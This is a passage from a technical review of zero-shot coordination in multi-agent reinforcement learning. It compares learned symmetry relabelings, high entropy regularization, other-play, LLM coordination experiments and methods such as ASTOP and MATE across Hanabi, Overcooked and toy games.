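
The results in OvercookedV2 are harder to interpret. Muglich and colleagues used a kitchen with a recipe button. Each designer trained 12 self-play policies and used the cross-play objective to learn 16 relabelings from pairs of those policies.

The mean cross-play score rose from 6.74 for ordinary IPPO agents to 15.8 for agents trained with the learned relabelings, while the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores shrank from about 156 points to 12, almost entirely because agents did worse with their own partners. Muglich and colleagues present the smaller gap as more consistent coordination.

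Some loss in self-play is expected, because agents that press the button lose reward to get information that a private signal would convey without a penalty. However, those agents don't need a private signal once both can see the recipe, so it is unclear why they would lose more than four fifths of their score. If each soup is worth 20 points, as in the original game, the new agents average less than one successful delivery per episode with a stranger and less than one and a half with their own partner.

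One possible explanation is that the learned relabelings did not preserve the return, so the agents trained with partners who played badly. This would violate the optimality criterion. The method keeps the 16 best relabelings even if none of them lets two policies cooperate well, and this experiment did not require the transformation of actions to be one-to-one. Muglich and colleagues measured how well the relabelings preserved the return in Hanabi, but they report no such figure for OvercookedV2.

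The 9-point gain is also small compared with the differences between baselines. In what appears to be the same kitchen, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents averaged −55 in cross-play, about 60 points below Muglich and colleagues' baseline, although the two groups' agents had similar self-play scores. The scores in Muglich and colleagues' baseline also fell into two clusters, with some pairs highly compatible and others not at all. With only five agents, the average depends heavily on how many happen to share a convention.

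### Limits of the approach

One of the two main limitations Muglich and colleagues name is that their relabelings are bijections on actions and observations, which cannot connect all incompatible policies. In the two-stage lever game with two levers, for example, no such relabeling turns repeating into switching, so agents trained with expected-return symmetries fail there just as ordinary other-play agents do. Muglich and colleagues suggest looking for broader classes of symmetry.

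Success also depends heavily on the policies in the pool. If every run happens to use the same convention, the pool contains no evidence of the alternatives, although the exchange-based search can still find a relabeling that leads to them by chance. Poor policies are also a problem, as they were for Bullard and colleagues. Learning is also very sensitive to its starting point, and in Hanabi and OvercookedV2 the observation network had to be initialized as the identity map.

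## Reaching symmetric policies through high entropy regularization

Learned relabelings greatly raised the cross-play scores of IPPO agents in Hanabi. In *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, Forkel and Foerster (2025) got higher scores with ordinary IPPO, mainly by raising the entropy coefficient α, the weight on a training bonus for random action choices, from the usual 0.01 to 0.05. With more co-authors, they then worked out why this bonus should make separately trained agents agree.

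### How randomness stops a preference from growing

The two approaching robots settle on a side because a small early preference reinforces itself. An entropy bonus pushes both robots back towards random choices, and if it is strong enough, the preference disappears.

Suppose both robots follow the same policy, in which left is slightly more likely than right, by $d$. With payoffs of 2 for matching sides and −2 for opposite sides, going left is worth $4d$ more than going right. Under an entropy bonus, training settles where the log ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their values divided by α, which is $4d/\alpha$ here. If each side has a probability of about $x$, this log ratio corresponds to a difference in probability of $4xd/\alpha$. The preference for left therefore shrinks if α is greater than $4x$ and grows if it is smaller. Solving for $x$ as well gives a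 threshold for α of about 1.1.

At α = 1.2, the robots go left 28% of the time, go right 28% of the time, and slow down 44% of the time. They earn only 0.69 on average, but slowing down is now the most likely action. After training, the designer makes the policy greedy, so it always takes its most likely action and chooses evenly among ties. Each robot then always slows down and earns 1 with any partner trained the same way.

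### What the theorem guarantees

Forkel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policies that store a separate number, called a logit, for every action at every possible history. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Training changes the logits $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla^{\alpha}_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau_t)\big)\Big].$$

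The first term improves the return, and the second makes the choice at each history more random.

The theorem states that every Dec-POMDP has some finite threshold $\alpha'$. For any α above it, there is exactly one set of logits at which this direction is zero, so that training stops. The resulting policy is symmetry-equivariant, and training reaches it from every starting point. (Adding the same constant to all the logits at one history changes nothing, so the theorem fixes their sum at zero.)

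The proof depends on what must hold where training stops:

$$\theta^i(a\mid\tau^i) = \frac{Q^i_\pi(\tau^i,a)}{\alpha} + c(\tau^i),$$

where $Q^i_\pi(\tau^i,a)$ is the expected return of an action and $c(\tau^i)$ is the same for all actions at that history. This is the condition for a Boltzmann exploratory policy. Several policies can satisfy it when α is small, as the two-action game with an immediate and a delayed reward showed. But rewards are bounded, so a large α makes all the logits small and every solution nearly random. In that region, a change in one agent's behaviour moves its partner's logits by less than the entropy bonus pulls them back, which leaves only one solution.

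The solution respects the symmetries because it is unique. Relabeling the logits by a symmetry relabels the training direction in the same way, so a relabeled solution is also a solution. Since there is only one, every symmetry must map it to itself. To show that training reaches this solution from any starting point, Forkel and colleagues first bound the logits at the opening step of the game, then at each later step in turn. Once all the logits are small enough, the distance to the solution keeps shrinking.

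Uniqueness is a stronger property than equivariance. Other-play can lead two runs to different symmetry-equivariant policies, such as repeating and switching in the two-stage lever game, whereas all runs above the threshold reach the same policy. That policy can still be poor. In the lever game, any α above 1 makes the players choose at random in both rounds, even after a match. Making them greedy doesn't help because the levers are exactly tied. The players still earn 0 on average, while players who agreed to repeat would earn ½.

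Real training also differs from the training the theorem describes. No program can store a logit for every history in Hanabi, so agents use neural networks, and they estimate the training direction from a limited number of games. An earlier version of the proof used a result about noisy training steps, but the current theorem covers only training that follows the exact direction continuously. The theorem also gives no practical way to calculate the threshold, which may be so high that the agents learn nothing useful.

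### Why the form of the bonus matters

Many reinforcement learning methods use a slightly different target, the maximum-entropy objective, which adds the entropy to the return:

$$J^{\alpha}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tau_t)\big)\Big].$$

An agent that maximizes this sum benefits from reaching situations where it or its partner can act more randomly. In Forkel and colleagues' training direction, the entropy bonus affects only the choice at the current history, and future randomness has no value of its own. The two approaches are the same in one-step games, but in longer games the maximum-entropy objective can reward agents for breaking a symmetry, no matter how large α is.

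Suppose two players each choose left or right and earn no reward at all. If they match, each then chooses among ten further actions, and if not, each has only one action left. The entropy of an even choice among ten actions is ln 10, or about 2.3, so a match adds 4.6α to the team's total. Players who choose sides at random get 1.39α for that choice and match half the time, for a total of 3.69α. If both go left 99% of the time, they get only 0.11α for the first choice but almost always match, for a total of 4.63α. Going right 99% of the time is equally good. Raising α multiplies all these totals by the same factor, so the symmetric policy always scores lower. With Forkel and colleagues' training direction, every action in this game has the same value, so the players make every choice at random at any positive α.

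### The cat-and-dog game

Even when high entropy produces a symmetric policy, another symmetric policy may be much better. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of the game in which Alice signals a pet to Bob. Neither light signal carries a penalty and both pets give the same rewards, so exchanging cat and dog is a true symmetry. Bob gets 10 for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong one, and 1 for bailing out. Alice can use the light, reveal the pet at a penalty of 3, or bail out for a reward of 1.

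The two conventions for signaling the pet with the light each score 10 in self-play but −10 when paired with each other. If Alice's policy must be symmetry-equivariant, her best option is to reveal the pet, which scores $10 - 3 = 7$.

Forkel and Foerster trained 12 agents with various entropy coefficients, then made them greedy. At α = 8.1 and above, Alice preferred to reveal the pet, and Bob preferred to bail out if he saw only a light.

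The value of 8.1 follows from how the two players' preferences feed each other. Suppose that after seeing "on", the probability of a cat is $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is small. For Bob, guessing "cat" is then worth $10r$ and guessing "dog" $-10r$. If he makes each guess with probability $b$ when the light tells him nothing, he is now more likely to guess "cat" than "dog" by $20rb/\alpha$. That makes "on" worth $400rb/\alpha$ more than "off" to Alice when she sees a cat. Her response makes the light informative by a new amount,

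$$r' = \frac{200\,b}{\alpha^2}\,r.$$

The code dies out if $\alpha^2 > 200b$. Since $b$ is about 0.32 at these coefficients, the threshold is about 8.0.

At α = 8.1, Alice reveals the pet in about a third of the training games. When she does, Bob guesses correctly 71% of the time. That accuracy makes revealing worth 3.7 to her, compared with 1 for bailing out. When both act greedily, Bob always guesses correctly and they earn 7.

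Alice and Bob would also earn 7 at slightly lower coefficients. At 7.5, 7.7 and 7.9, they still slightly preferred one of the codes, but Alice's most likely action was to reveal the pet, so the greedy Alice never used the light. Forkel and Foerster therefore recommend raising α only until greedy self-play and cross-play scores are equal, which can happen before the policy is fully symmetric.

When the entropy coefficient is above about 16.8, Bob guesses so randomly in training that Alice does better by bailing out, and the team earns 1 instead of 7 when both play greedily. The useful range in this game is therefore roughly 8 to 17.

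If the penalty for revealing the pet is 8, no value of α both eliminates the secret codes and leaves Alice preferring to reveal the pet. Revealing is still the best symmetric choice, worth $10 - 8 = 2$ against 1 for bailing out. But in training, Alice prefers it only if Bob's answers are worth more than 9 on average, which requires α to be below about 4, and the secret codes persist until α reaches 8. By then, revealing the pet is worth about −1.3 to Alice, so she bails out. In Forkel and Foerster's experiments, too, no coefficient produced agents that avoided the codes and preferred to reveal.

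With high entropy regularization, Alice learns the best response to a Bob who still makes many mistakes, while the greedy Bob she later plays with makes none. Other-play avoids this problem because it removes the codes by relabeling and can let Bob become accurate. Forkel and Foerster note that both other-play and off-belief learning find the policy with a return of 2.

High entropy regularization fails in a one-step game for the same reason. Two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 3 if both choose the first or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. With a partner who acts at random, the first two actions each earn 1 on average and the third earns ⅔. High entropy therefore leads both players to choose evenly between the first two, which earns 1.5 on average. They would earn 2 by always choosing the third.

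### Hanabi

In the cat-and-dog game, the best codes earn 10 and the best symmetric policy earns 7. The gap appears to be tiny in Hanabi, since other-play barely lowered self-play scores, so high entropy regularization should lose little by favoring symmetric policies. In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues report a cross-play score of 15.45 with an entropy coefficient α of 0.01 and 24.45 with α = 0.05.

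Off-team learning had the best earlier score, 24.30. It extends off-belief learning, which trains a new policy to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, while assuming everyone will follow the new policy from then on. The high-entropy agents scored only slightly higher, but they needed no belief model or list of symmetries. Each run took 10 billion steps of play.

With more players, Forkel and colleagues formed teams whose members each came from a different run. The scores below come from agents whose networks had one part that received everything except the players' hands and another that also received the hands of the agent's partners.

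| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 0.05 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
| **Three** | 0.05 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| **Four** | 0.05 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| **Five** | 0.08 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

The best earlier cross-play score with three players was 23.02, and Forkel and Foerster knew of no earlier scores for four or five. The choice of network matters more in larger teams. A simpler recurrent network matched the scores above with two players, but with five it reached only 21.27 in cross-play, compared with 23.32 in self-play.

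The parameter λ mattered as well as entropy. IPPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, which makes the estimates of how good each action was less noisy. A higher λ makes those estimates rely more on actual rewards and less on the critic. If the critic wrongly rates a red hint above an equivalent blue one, it can lead the agent to adopt a private code even when the entropy bonus is strong. The next table shows two-player scores at α = 0.05, with four runs for each value of λ.

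| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 22.45 | 24.43 | 24.51 | 24.47 | 24.31 | 14.96 |
| **Cross-play** | 20.09 | 7.94 | 16.18 | 24.48 | 24.23 | 14.96 |

At λ = 0.5, the agents scored more than 24 with their own partners but less than 8 with each other, despite the high entropy coefficient. At λ = 1, the two scores were identical, but the agents played badly with everyone, so equal scores are not enough to show that the method worked.

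The score of 15.45 at α = 0.01 is also uncertain. In their experiments with λ, Forkel and colleagues report 22.78 for four runs with the same coefficient and λ = 0.9. By that score, raising the entropy coefficient gained about 1.7 points instead of 9. Four runs are a small sample when some agents cannot play with others at all, and the standard errors for several settings in that experiment exceed 6 points.

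Treutlein and colleagues' proposal for zero-shot coordination leaves unclear whether designers may agree on a specific entropy coefficient. Forkel and Foerster trained agents at ten coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 and paired them all with each other. Agents with different coefficients cooperated well once the coefficients were high enough. In Hanabi, designers could therefore agree to use a high coefficient and each choose their own value.

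### Overcooked, Yokai and other games

Forkel and colleagues also tested the method in the original Overcooked. In Cramped Room, with 16 runs per coefficient, cross-play scores approached self-play scores as α rose, and greedy agents did better than agents that kept acting randomly. This may have little to do with symmetries, because Gessler and colleagues traced most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in this game to unfamiliar situations, and agents that act more randomly in training see more situations.

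*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that tuning the entropy coefficient did not make IPPO agents cooperate reliably with new partners in Overcooked or Tag. The paper concludes that entropy regularization is not a principled way to prepare agents for this.

Yokai is a harder test. In this cooperative game, players look at face-down cards in secret and try to move cards of the same colour together. Forkel and colleagues used a version with a three-by-three layout and a memory aid for the cards. As they raised the entropy coefficient, the agents stopped coordinating even with their own partners before the gap between self-play and cross-play had closed. This resembles the result in the cat-and-dog game with the costly reveal. A likely reason in both games is that a player's careful hints help little while the partner acts almost at random.

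A moderate increase in the entropy coefficient can still help in Yokai. Wolski and colleagues trained agents there with other-play and got better self-play scores with α = 0.05 than with 0.01 for every type of network they tried. Other-play already removes some of the arbitrary choices, so the coefficient may not need to be high enough to remove them all.

Benintendi and colleagues tested high-entropy IPPO in three more games. In OvercookedV2, the gap closed only after self-play scores had fallen. In Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must pick up apples together, it never closed completely. In their card game, where the players can point at cards for seven rounds before choosing, the gap stayed open even at α = 100,000.

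The card game's result looks inconsistent with the theorem, since a coefficient that large should make the policy almost perfectly random. The step that makes the policy greedy may explain this. All five cards are equivalent, so in theory the greedy player chooses evenly among them, but a trained network almost never produces exact ties. If its output for one card is slightly higher because of its random starting weights, the greedy player always picks that card, and so does its partner, which has the same network. An agent from another run may pick a different one.

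### What a fair baseline would be

These results make it harder to interpret experiments in which symmetry-based methods beat ordinary self-play. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues' IPPO agents scored about 20 points more in cross-play than Muglich and colleagues' IPPO baseline. Differences in α, λ, the network and the implementation can therefore matter more than the learned relabelings, which added 17 points. A method that beats an untuned baseline fixes a failure of ordinary training, but the fix may not require knowing or discovering the symmetries.

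The symmetry-based methods' scores might also rise with other settings. A fair comparison would tune the entropy coefficient and λ separately for each method, using cross-play scores between runs that are excluded from the final test. Forkel and colleagues recommend that researchers try a much wider range of entropy coefficients than usual. Computation also matters, since learning the candidate relabelings for Hanabi took as many steps of play as 14 of Forkel and colleagues' runs.

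Two-player Hanabi no longer distinguishes the methods well, because tuned IPPO agents score almost as much with agents they did not train with as with their training partners. The cat-and-dog game with the costly reveal is more informative, because other-play finds the policy with a return of 2, which entropy regularization misses at every coefficient. Larger games like it would show whether using symmetries still helps when the baseline is well tuned.

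## The objection that symmetries are seldom known

Unlike high entropy regularization and learned relabelings, other-play requires designers to list a task's symmetries. Critics doubt that the designers of real systems could produce such a list. Hu and colleagues recognized the difficulty in 2020 and left finding symmetries automatically to future work. The objection combines several claims, some much stronger than others.

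### Lists that leave something out

The symmetries of Hanabi are unusually easy to list because its rules are short and never change, and its five colours differ only in name. Strawn and Ayanian, in *Symmetry Agnostic Learning for Multi-Robot Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that other-play is hard to apply to robots because the designer has to work out the symmetries by hand, which takes time and a detailed understanding of the task. The designer may also waste effort looking for symmetries that don't exist or that the robots will never encounter. In their own experiments, Strawn and Ayanian specified the symmetries by hand when two robots chose among four locations, but not for larger teams, so with three or more robots they could compare their method only with self-play.

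Hu and colleagues' example, vehicles from different firms, is harder still. The designers would need a list of symmetries for each traffic situation before it arose, or a program that could work one out on the spot. Suppose two cars meet where a parked van leaves room for only one to pass. In a diagram the cars are interchangeable, but on a real street one may be closer to the gap, going uphill, or have a cyclist behind it. Real vehicles do have trouble with such ties, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* cites a 2024 video of two Waymo cars failing to coordinate.

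Results from OvercookedV2 suggest that an incomplete list of symmetries can weaken other-play. Gessler and colleagues gave other-play one symmetry, the exchange of the two recipe ingredients, and its cross-play score was 47. Benintendi and colleagues used the same symmetry but centred each cook's view on the cook instead of using a fixed map of the kitchen, and the score was 116.8. They found that agents with the fixed map developed conventions tied to particular places, which exchanging ingredients does not prevent.

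They caution that the two scores are not directly comparable. It is also unclear whether the missing items were symmetries, because places in a fixed kitchen usually differ in ways that matter to a cook. Still, their IPPO agents, trained with the centred view and no relabeling, scored 104.2. The symmetry on the list therefore added only about 13 points, which is less than the standard error of the IPPO score.

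An incomplete list of symmetries still helps, because each group of relabelings that a designer supplies removes the private codes it covers. In Hanabi, colour permutations alone raised the cross-play scores of SAD agents by almost 13 points.

### Tasks that are only nearly symmetric

Real options are rarely exactly equal, and even a tiny difference breaks a symmetry. If the nine 1-point levers in the lever game instead paid from 1.000 to 1.008 in steps of 0.001, while the tenth still paid 0.9, swapping any two levers would change their rewards. The only symmetry left would be the one that leaves every lever in place, so other-play would become self-play.

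This does no harm if both designers know the rewards exactly. The best policy is to pull the 1.008 lever, which both can identify by its reward alone, and their agents earn 1.008 every time.

Now suppose that each designer measures the rewards separately, with a typical error of 0.02. The errors are much larger than the differences between the nine levers, so the lever that looks best to each designer is close to a random pick. Their agents match only slightly more often than one time in nine and earn about 0.12. Both designers can still recognize the 0.9 lever, because its reward is about five typical errors below the others. If they treated the other nine as interchangeable, other-play would send both agents to the 0.9 lever, earning 0.9. Treating nearly equal options as equal therefore greatly increases what the agents earn when the designers are unsure of the rewards, and reduces it by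 about 0.11 when they are sure.

Anwar and colleagues make this criticism more generally. They point out that, for agents trained in simulators, common knowledge of the task means that every designer has an identical copy of the simulator. The designers would have to agree on the details of its implementation or share its code, which is hard for parties who don't know each other. Anwar and colleagues give the example of rescue robots from different manufacturers, with different sensors, sent to an earthquake zone.

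They solve this by treating the uncertainty as part of the task. The true task becomes a hidden part of the state, and each designer's noisy description of it becomes an observation for the agent. The result is an ordinary Dec-POMDP that all the designers know, provided they share the assumptions behind it.

This also restores the symmetries. In one of their games, two players choose among three levers and lose 2 points if they choose differently. The reward for matching on each lever is drawn at random, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and each player sees the rewards with errors. Once the rewards are drawn, they are unequal, so the levers are not symmetric. But all three rewards come from the same distribution, so any permutation of the levers is a symmetry of the game before the draw, and other-play can relabel them.

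A pair trained together without relabeling can avoid mismatches by always pulling lever 1, which earns 5 on average. Two players who see the rewards exactly can earn about 6.7 by always pulling the best lever. As players see the rewards less accurately, choosing the lever that looks best leads to more mismatches, so the private convention of pulling lever 1 becomes more attractive.

Anwar and colleagues report that self-play agents generally did badly with partners from other runs. Agents trained with other-play on the noisy games coordinated well with partners whose errors were as large as their own. When one partner had larger errors, the pair did only as well as a pair in which both partners had errors that large.

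Training with many different error sizes solved this when the game lasted 16 rounds and players saw each other's previous move. A player who saw the exact rewards, paired with one whose errors had a standard deviation of 5, then did about as well as two players who both saw them exactly. This training helped little in a one-round game, where players cannot learn from each other, or when only one partner had trained this way.

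This is a good answer to the problem of near symmetry, but the designers still have to agree on how likely the possible tasks are and how the errors arise. The agents in the 16-round game still did well when these assumptions were somewhat wrong. Anwar and colleagues call their investigation preliminary, and their other-play agents also trained with a known list of symmetries, the permutations of the levers.

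### Designers whose lists differ

Designers with different simulators could also end up with different lists of symmetries. Anwar and colleagues come closest to making this criticism, but the agents in their lever games have the same symmetries and differ only in what they measure.

A mismatch between lists of symmetries can be harmless. Suppose two firms build robots that must pass each other head-on, and only one firm's simulator includes the kerb along one side of the path. That firm's model has no left-right symmetry, so its robots learn to swerve away from the kerb. The other firm's robots learn to slow down. With the usual payoffs, a pair with one robot from each firm earns 1, the same as a pair in which both slow down.

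In the lever game with one 0.9 lever, the same kind of disagreement leads to a very low score. If one designer wrongly lists all ten levers as interchangeable, their agent pulls one at random. A partner with the correct list always pulls the 0.9 lever, so the pair scores 0.09 on average, even less than if both designers had made the mistake. The two games differ because slowing down works with any partner, while the 0.9 lever gives a reward only if the partner pulls it too.

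Designers could try to avoid this by agreeing on a procedure for producing the list. If the procedure looks for exact symmetries, however, even a tiny difference between two simulators can put a relabeling on one designer's list but not the other's. A procedure that tolerates small differences is less fragile, but two designers may still get different answers in a borderline case. The most relevant evidence comes from Hanabi, where agents cooperated well even though each designer had learned a separate list of relabelings, but those designers all trained on identical rules.

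### Conventions that no list covers

Even a complete list of symmetries that all the designers share covers only conventions that a relabeling can turn into one another. For example, it does not cover the clash between repeating and switching in the two-stage lever game, or the Hanabi code in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card".

This claim is the best supported of all, but it would hold even if designers knew all the task's symmetries, so it is not really about what they know. It applies to every method that only makes policies respect those symmetries. Tie-breaking, learned relabelings and high entropy regularization each deal with some of these conventions.

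Benintendi and colleagues raise the related problem that removing arbitrary conventions doesn't give agents anything to use instead. In their five-card game, other-play stops players from always choosing green but leaves them choosing at random.

### Names that both sides know

Critics can argue that other-play discards useful information by deliberately ignoring names. People share names for colours, places and numbers, and language models learn those names from text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested whether language models can use these shared names to coordinate. It studied "text agents", which choose each move after reading a description of the game, and "code agents", which write a program that plays for both players. The prompts told the agents to aim for a high score with unfamiliar partners.

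Names clearly helped in some games. In a small variant of Hanabi, code agents coordinated almost perfectly because they all matched the letters A and C, in order, with the numbers 1 and 2. Traditional zero-shot methods cannot use that order, so they choose a safe option that earns less. Text agents also did about as well as people in a game where players must match a hint to a card with similar features.

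In other games, names did harm. The original version of the small Hanabi game has a single best strategy, which pairs A with 2 and C with 1. Some code agents preferred alphabetical order, so they clashed with agents that had found the better strategy. In another game, one lever pays the highest reward, 1.01, and a different lever has a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six of its runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward, and the other models went back and forth. An agent that ignored the picture and knew the exact rewards would not have faced this conflict.

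The paper also tested the cat-and-dog game. Using the light carries no penalty, and a guess earns the usual 10 points if correct and −10 if wrong. Revealing the pet deducts 5 points, which allows a certain total of 5. Text agents paired with different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean "cat", while in one recorded failure GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each treated its own reading as the natural one.

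Code agents had similar difficulties. Some paired "cat" with "on" because they listed "on" before "off", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". Translation can also reverse alphabetical order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

The argument for using names therefore depends on how likely the partner is to read them the same way. If Bob reads Alice's signal as she intended with probability $q$, and always guesses, signalling earns

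$$10q - 10(1 - q) = 20q - 10,$$

which is more than 5 only if $q$ is above ¾. Gemini 3 Pro paired with itself met this standard, but pairs of different models did not.

Other-play can take shared names into account. If both agents can read the names on the light switch, the names are part of what they observe, so exchanging "on" and "off" is no longer a symmetry, and the designer should remove it from the list of symmetries. But removing it gives the agents no reason to choose one code over the other, so separate training runs may still disagree unless the agents also share a rule for reading the names.

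More capable models do not reliably solve this. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy, while several stronger ones did not. In later tests, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed the pet more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it went from revealing the pet about 75% of the time to about 5%, and always turned the light on instead, whichever pet it saw.

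The paper's remedy is a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text that designers agree to put in every agent's prompt. Under the handwritten version, agents should avoid any signal that they could replace with a different, equivalent one. This is close to the principle behind other-play, but the model has to spot the equivalent options itself, so nobody needs to list them. With this text in their prompts, text agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently revealed the pet. The text lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

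It helped code agents much less, and they improved in only two games. It also made some agents too cautious, so they chose the safe option even when they could have established a convention during play. These games are tiny, so the results do not show that a language model could recognize the symmetries of a busy junction.

### Robots choosing locations

For some tasks, designers can identify the symmetries from the problem. Strawn and Ayanian study one such task, in which each robot chooses a location on a graph, as drones might when fighting a wildfire. The team's reward is the average value of the chosen locations minus a penalty for travel, or zero if two robots choose the same location.

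In Strawn and Ayanian's simplest graph, two robots earn 1.0 if each takes a different one of the two valuable locations in the middle, but nothing determines which robot takes which. Each robot also has a less valuable location nearby, and they earn 0.8 if both use these instead. When the researchers specified the symmetry by hand, other-play learned to use the nearby locations.

Their own method, Automatic Symmetry Tracking Other-Play (ASTOP), records joint actions during training and groups those that earned the same reward, so it does not need a list of symmetries. When a robot is about to take part in a joint action, ASTOP draws another joint action from the same group and randomly mixes the two. In the simple graph, sending robot A to location 3 and B to location 5 earns 1.0, and so does the reverse. Mixing them sends both robots to the same location half the time, so the group's average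 reward falls to 0.5, and the robots learn to prefer the 0.8 option.

With two robots, ASTOP and other-play both earned 0.8 with partners from separate runs, while self-play earned less than 0.6. Strawn and Ayanian then tested ASTOP and self-play on 1,200 random graphs for each team size. With two robots and five locations, ASTOP scored 0.906 and self-play 0.847. With five robots and eleven locations, ASTOP scored 0.934 and self-play 0.654.

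They also flew the policies on small quadrotors. A pair with ASTOP policies earned 0.84, a pair with self-play policies earned 0.52, and a mixed pair earned 0.92. The mixed pair probably did best because the self-play robot took a valuable middle location while the ASTOP robot kept out of its way.

Equal reward is a poor substitute for symmetry, however. Suppose all ten levers pay 1 for a match, but one also pays 0.5 if only one player pulls it. Both players could identify that lever by its payoffs alone and earn 1 every time, yet ASTOP would group it with the other nine. ASTOP can also miss near symmetries, because it puts joint actions that earn 1.00 and 1.01 into different groups. Strawn and Ayanian acknowledge that they still need to show it can scale to larger problems, since it stores every joint action it encounters.

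### Populations that share opinions

Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, use other-play to make a simulated society more realistic. Up to 1,000 agents on a social network try to guess whether a hidden fact is 0 or 1. Some or all of them receive a noisy private signal, and all of them see their neighbours' guesses. Agents can abstain. If they guess, they earn 0.1 for being right and lose 0.2 for being wrong. They earn or lose the same amounts for agreeing or disagreeing with neighbours, and a weight α sets how much accuracy counts compared with agreement.

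Agents that trained together could agree in advance to start by guessing 0. At α = 0.2, a population that did this would earn 0.08 per agent for agreement at each step and lose 0.01 on average for inaccuracy, even though the agents had learned nothing. Real people have no such arrangement about a question they have never seen.

The symmetries are easy to list. One relabeling changes nothing, and the other exchanges 0 and 1 everywhere, including in the private signals, where $x$ becomes $1 - x$. Each agent gets one of the two at random at the start of an episode, so a rule such as "start with 0" no longer produces agreement. Seier and colleagues also had to adapt the objective because these agents do not all share one reward. Each agent maximizes its own expected return over everyone's random relabelings.

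Even this short list was incomplete at α = 0, where agents earn rewards only for agreeing, so the truth no longer matters. Swapping 0 and 1 in the private signals but not in the guesses is then also a symmetry. Since the signals all depend on the same hidden fact, agents could use them to coordinate, either by following their signals or by doing the opposite. Seier and colleagues prevented this by removing the signals. They could presumably have added the extra symmetry to the list instead.

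With these conventions gone, they compared the way agents divided their attention among neighbours to data on likes from the social network Bluesky. The agents matched the data best when agreement counted for 80% of their reward. In large social networks, agents with such incentives guessed the truth less often, and more of them gave answers they did not believe. These findings depend on a highly simplified model, which did not reproduce the pattern of attention in a network of members of the US Congress.

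### Agents that share their attention

The card players lack any signal from within the game about which card to choose, and Benintendi and colleagues add one to other-play. In people, this signal is joint attention. Two strangers who have to pick the same card can each look at the one they have in mind, notice where the other is looking, and settle on one.

Their method, MATE, trains agents with other-play and gives each one a map of where its partner's network attended at the previous step. Since the two agents see differently relabeled versions of the game during training, the program first translates the map into the receiver's version. A detector also identifies the objects that matter, such as cards or apples, and an extra training term rewards each agent for attending to the object its partner will attend to next. Agents need the detector only during training.

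The table compares MATE with ordinary IPPO self-play. In Level-Based Foraging, the agents had only 50 steps to collect their apples.

| | IPPO, own partner | IPPO, cross-play | MATE, own partner | MATE, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card game** | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| **Level-Based Foraging** | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| **OvercookedV2** | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

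MATE had the highest cross-play score in all three games, but its result in the card game shows only that a new channel of communication is useful, not that other-play missed a better strategy. Players in that game cannot see where their partners point. Without the attention maps, two players who respect the symmetries can match at most one time in five, which is what other-play achieved.

In OvercookedV2, where the cooks' views overlap only about two thirds of the time, the lead of high-entropy agents over other-play is uncertain. The best high-entropy agents scored 125.3 in cross-play and other-play scored 116.8, with standard errors of 14.4 and 10.9. Each method had only 12 runs, which gives six separate pairs.

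MATE still needs the list of symmetries. In the card game, Benintendi and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn. Without other-play, agents scored perfectly with their own partners but matched strangers only by chance, as in ordinary self-play. Removing the attention maps or the training term for objects also reduced cross-play scores to chance level.

The researchers supplied the lists of symmetries, which shuffled the colours and positions of the cards, reflected the foraging grid and exchanged the recipe ingredients. The foraging grid is square, so quarter turns may well be symmetries too, but the list does not include them.

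MATE also requires more agreement between designers than other-play does. Each agent must have an attention map, send it to its partner and read the one it receives, so rival firms would have to agree on a format and a way of locating objects in space. Benintendi and colleagues tested only AI partners and leave open whether the signal would work with people, who cannot transmit such a map directly.
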